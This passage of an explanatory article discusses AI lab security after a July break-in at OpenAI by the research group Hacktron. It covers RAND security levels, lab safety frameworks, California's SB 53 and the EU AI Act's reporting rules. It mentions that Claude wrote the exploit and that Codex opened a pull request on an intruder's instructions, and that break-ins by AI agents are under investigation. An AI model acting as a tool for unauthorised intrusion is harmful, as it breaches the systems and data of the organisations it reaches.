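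Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the one most directly based on RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends a level for each dangerous capability, starting at level 2 and rising to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Again, these levels apply to model weights. Google's own governance bodies judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the protection is sufficient.

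None of these promises would clearly have been broken if Hacktron had copied OpenAI's whole monorepo. That is a serious gap, because the labs treat their methods as valuable secrets. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, asked OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to withstand and to report its security incidents, which it had previously declined to do. It also called for a plan to reach RAND's level 5 if that became necessary. OpenAI has since disclosed more incidents, but outsiders still can't compare the Hacktron episode with a stated security goal, as they could if it had happened at Anthropic.

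### What the law required in July

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

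OpenAI almost certainly did not have to report Hacktron's access under this law. Unauthorised access counts only if it involves a model's weights and results in death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Opening one harmless pull request falls far short of that. The law also has a wider gap. If a thief copied a lab's best model, the access rule would not require the lab to report it until somebody was hurt.

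The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring companies with the most capable models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups, roughly RAND's class 3.

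The code's most detailed measures protect unreleased weights, but its general ones cover managing logins and installing security fixes promptly, both of which are relevant to the July episode. Signatories send their security plans to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so someone outside the company at least reads them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under the code. The code calls for a first report within five days when a company's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of weights. OpenAI's Codex was involved, but only as a tool that opened the pull request on an intruder's instructions. OpenAI could also argue that one harmless pull request, opened by researchers who reported themselves, was not serious. The wording may fit Anthropic at least as well, because Claude wrote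 the exploit, but Anthropic could not have reported that before learning of it.

Privacy law may also have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. Hacktron had administrative access to a forum with members' details, and European data protection law requires a company to notify a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. OpenAI may have decided that the researchers' good faith removed the risk. No report to any authority about the break-in is public, but these reports are often confidential.

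The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, eight days after the break-in. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first major cases may concern the labs' AI agents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after break-ins by their agents. The Next Web had earlier reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. That argument would be weak in a case like Hacktron's, where the intruders came in through products customers were already using.

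### Whether outsiders should set the rules

In 2024, RAND argued for outside involvement in lab security. It accepted that labs need to keep some security plans private, but warned that one security team's unusual view of the risks may have consequences far beyond its company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went further that year in his essay *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AI labs could not withstand a determined foreign government without their own government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree. They think some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without state support.

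The July break-in supports RAND's argument better than Aschenbrenner's. Getting into OpenAI's code did not require a state's resources, and a company can install the missing protections by itself. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to install them and still had not done so, which suggests that self-interest is not always enough.

Opponents worry that rules will be costly or unsuitable. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the EU code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but Kent Walker, who has the same role there, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Walker's point matters for security, because a regulator that collects detailed descriptions of every lab's defences becomes a target. It is a weaker argument against reporting incidents,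 because a lab can describe how an intruder got in without handing over its code.

The experts in RAND's 2026 study were similarly divided. They largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which place few burdens on labs, but disagreed about the higher levels, mostly over whether the extra security justified the damage to research. At level 4, a lab would restrict its researchers' foreign travel and ask about their relationships, and some of the people it most wants to hire would go elsewhere. A law that imposed level 4 on every lab would be hard to defend on the evidence from July, when measures from levels 2 and 3 would probably have been enough.

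Fixed rules also become outdated. The security levels are meant as a starting point, not a permanent standard, and attackers' tools improved noticeably during the two days Hacktron spent on the exploit. Brockman urges companies to improve their security with "unprecedented speed", but legislatures usually move slowly. A law could partly avoid this problem by specifying the kind of attacker a lab must withstand and letting the lab choose its defences, as the EU code does.

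Somebody independent would then have to test whether the defences work. Hacktron's July operation cost about $15,000 in tokens and time, so a lab could pay for one that size every week for about $780,000 a year. That is less than RAND's budget limit for a single class 3 attack.
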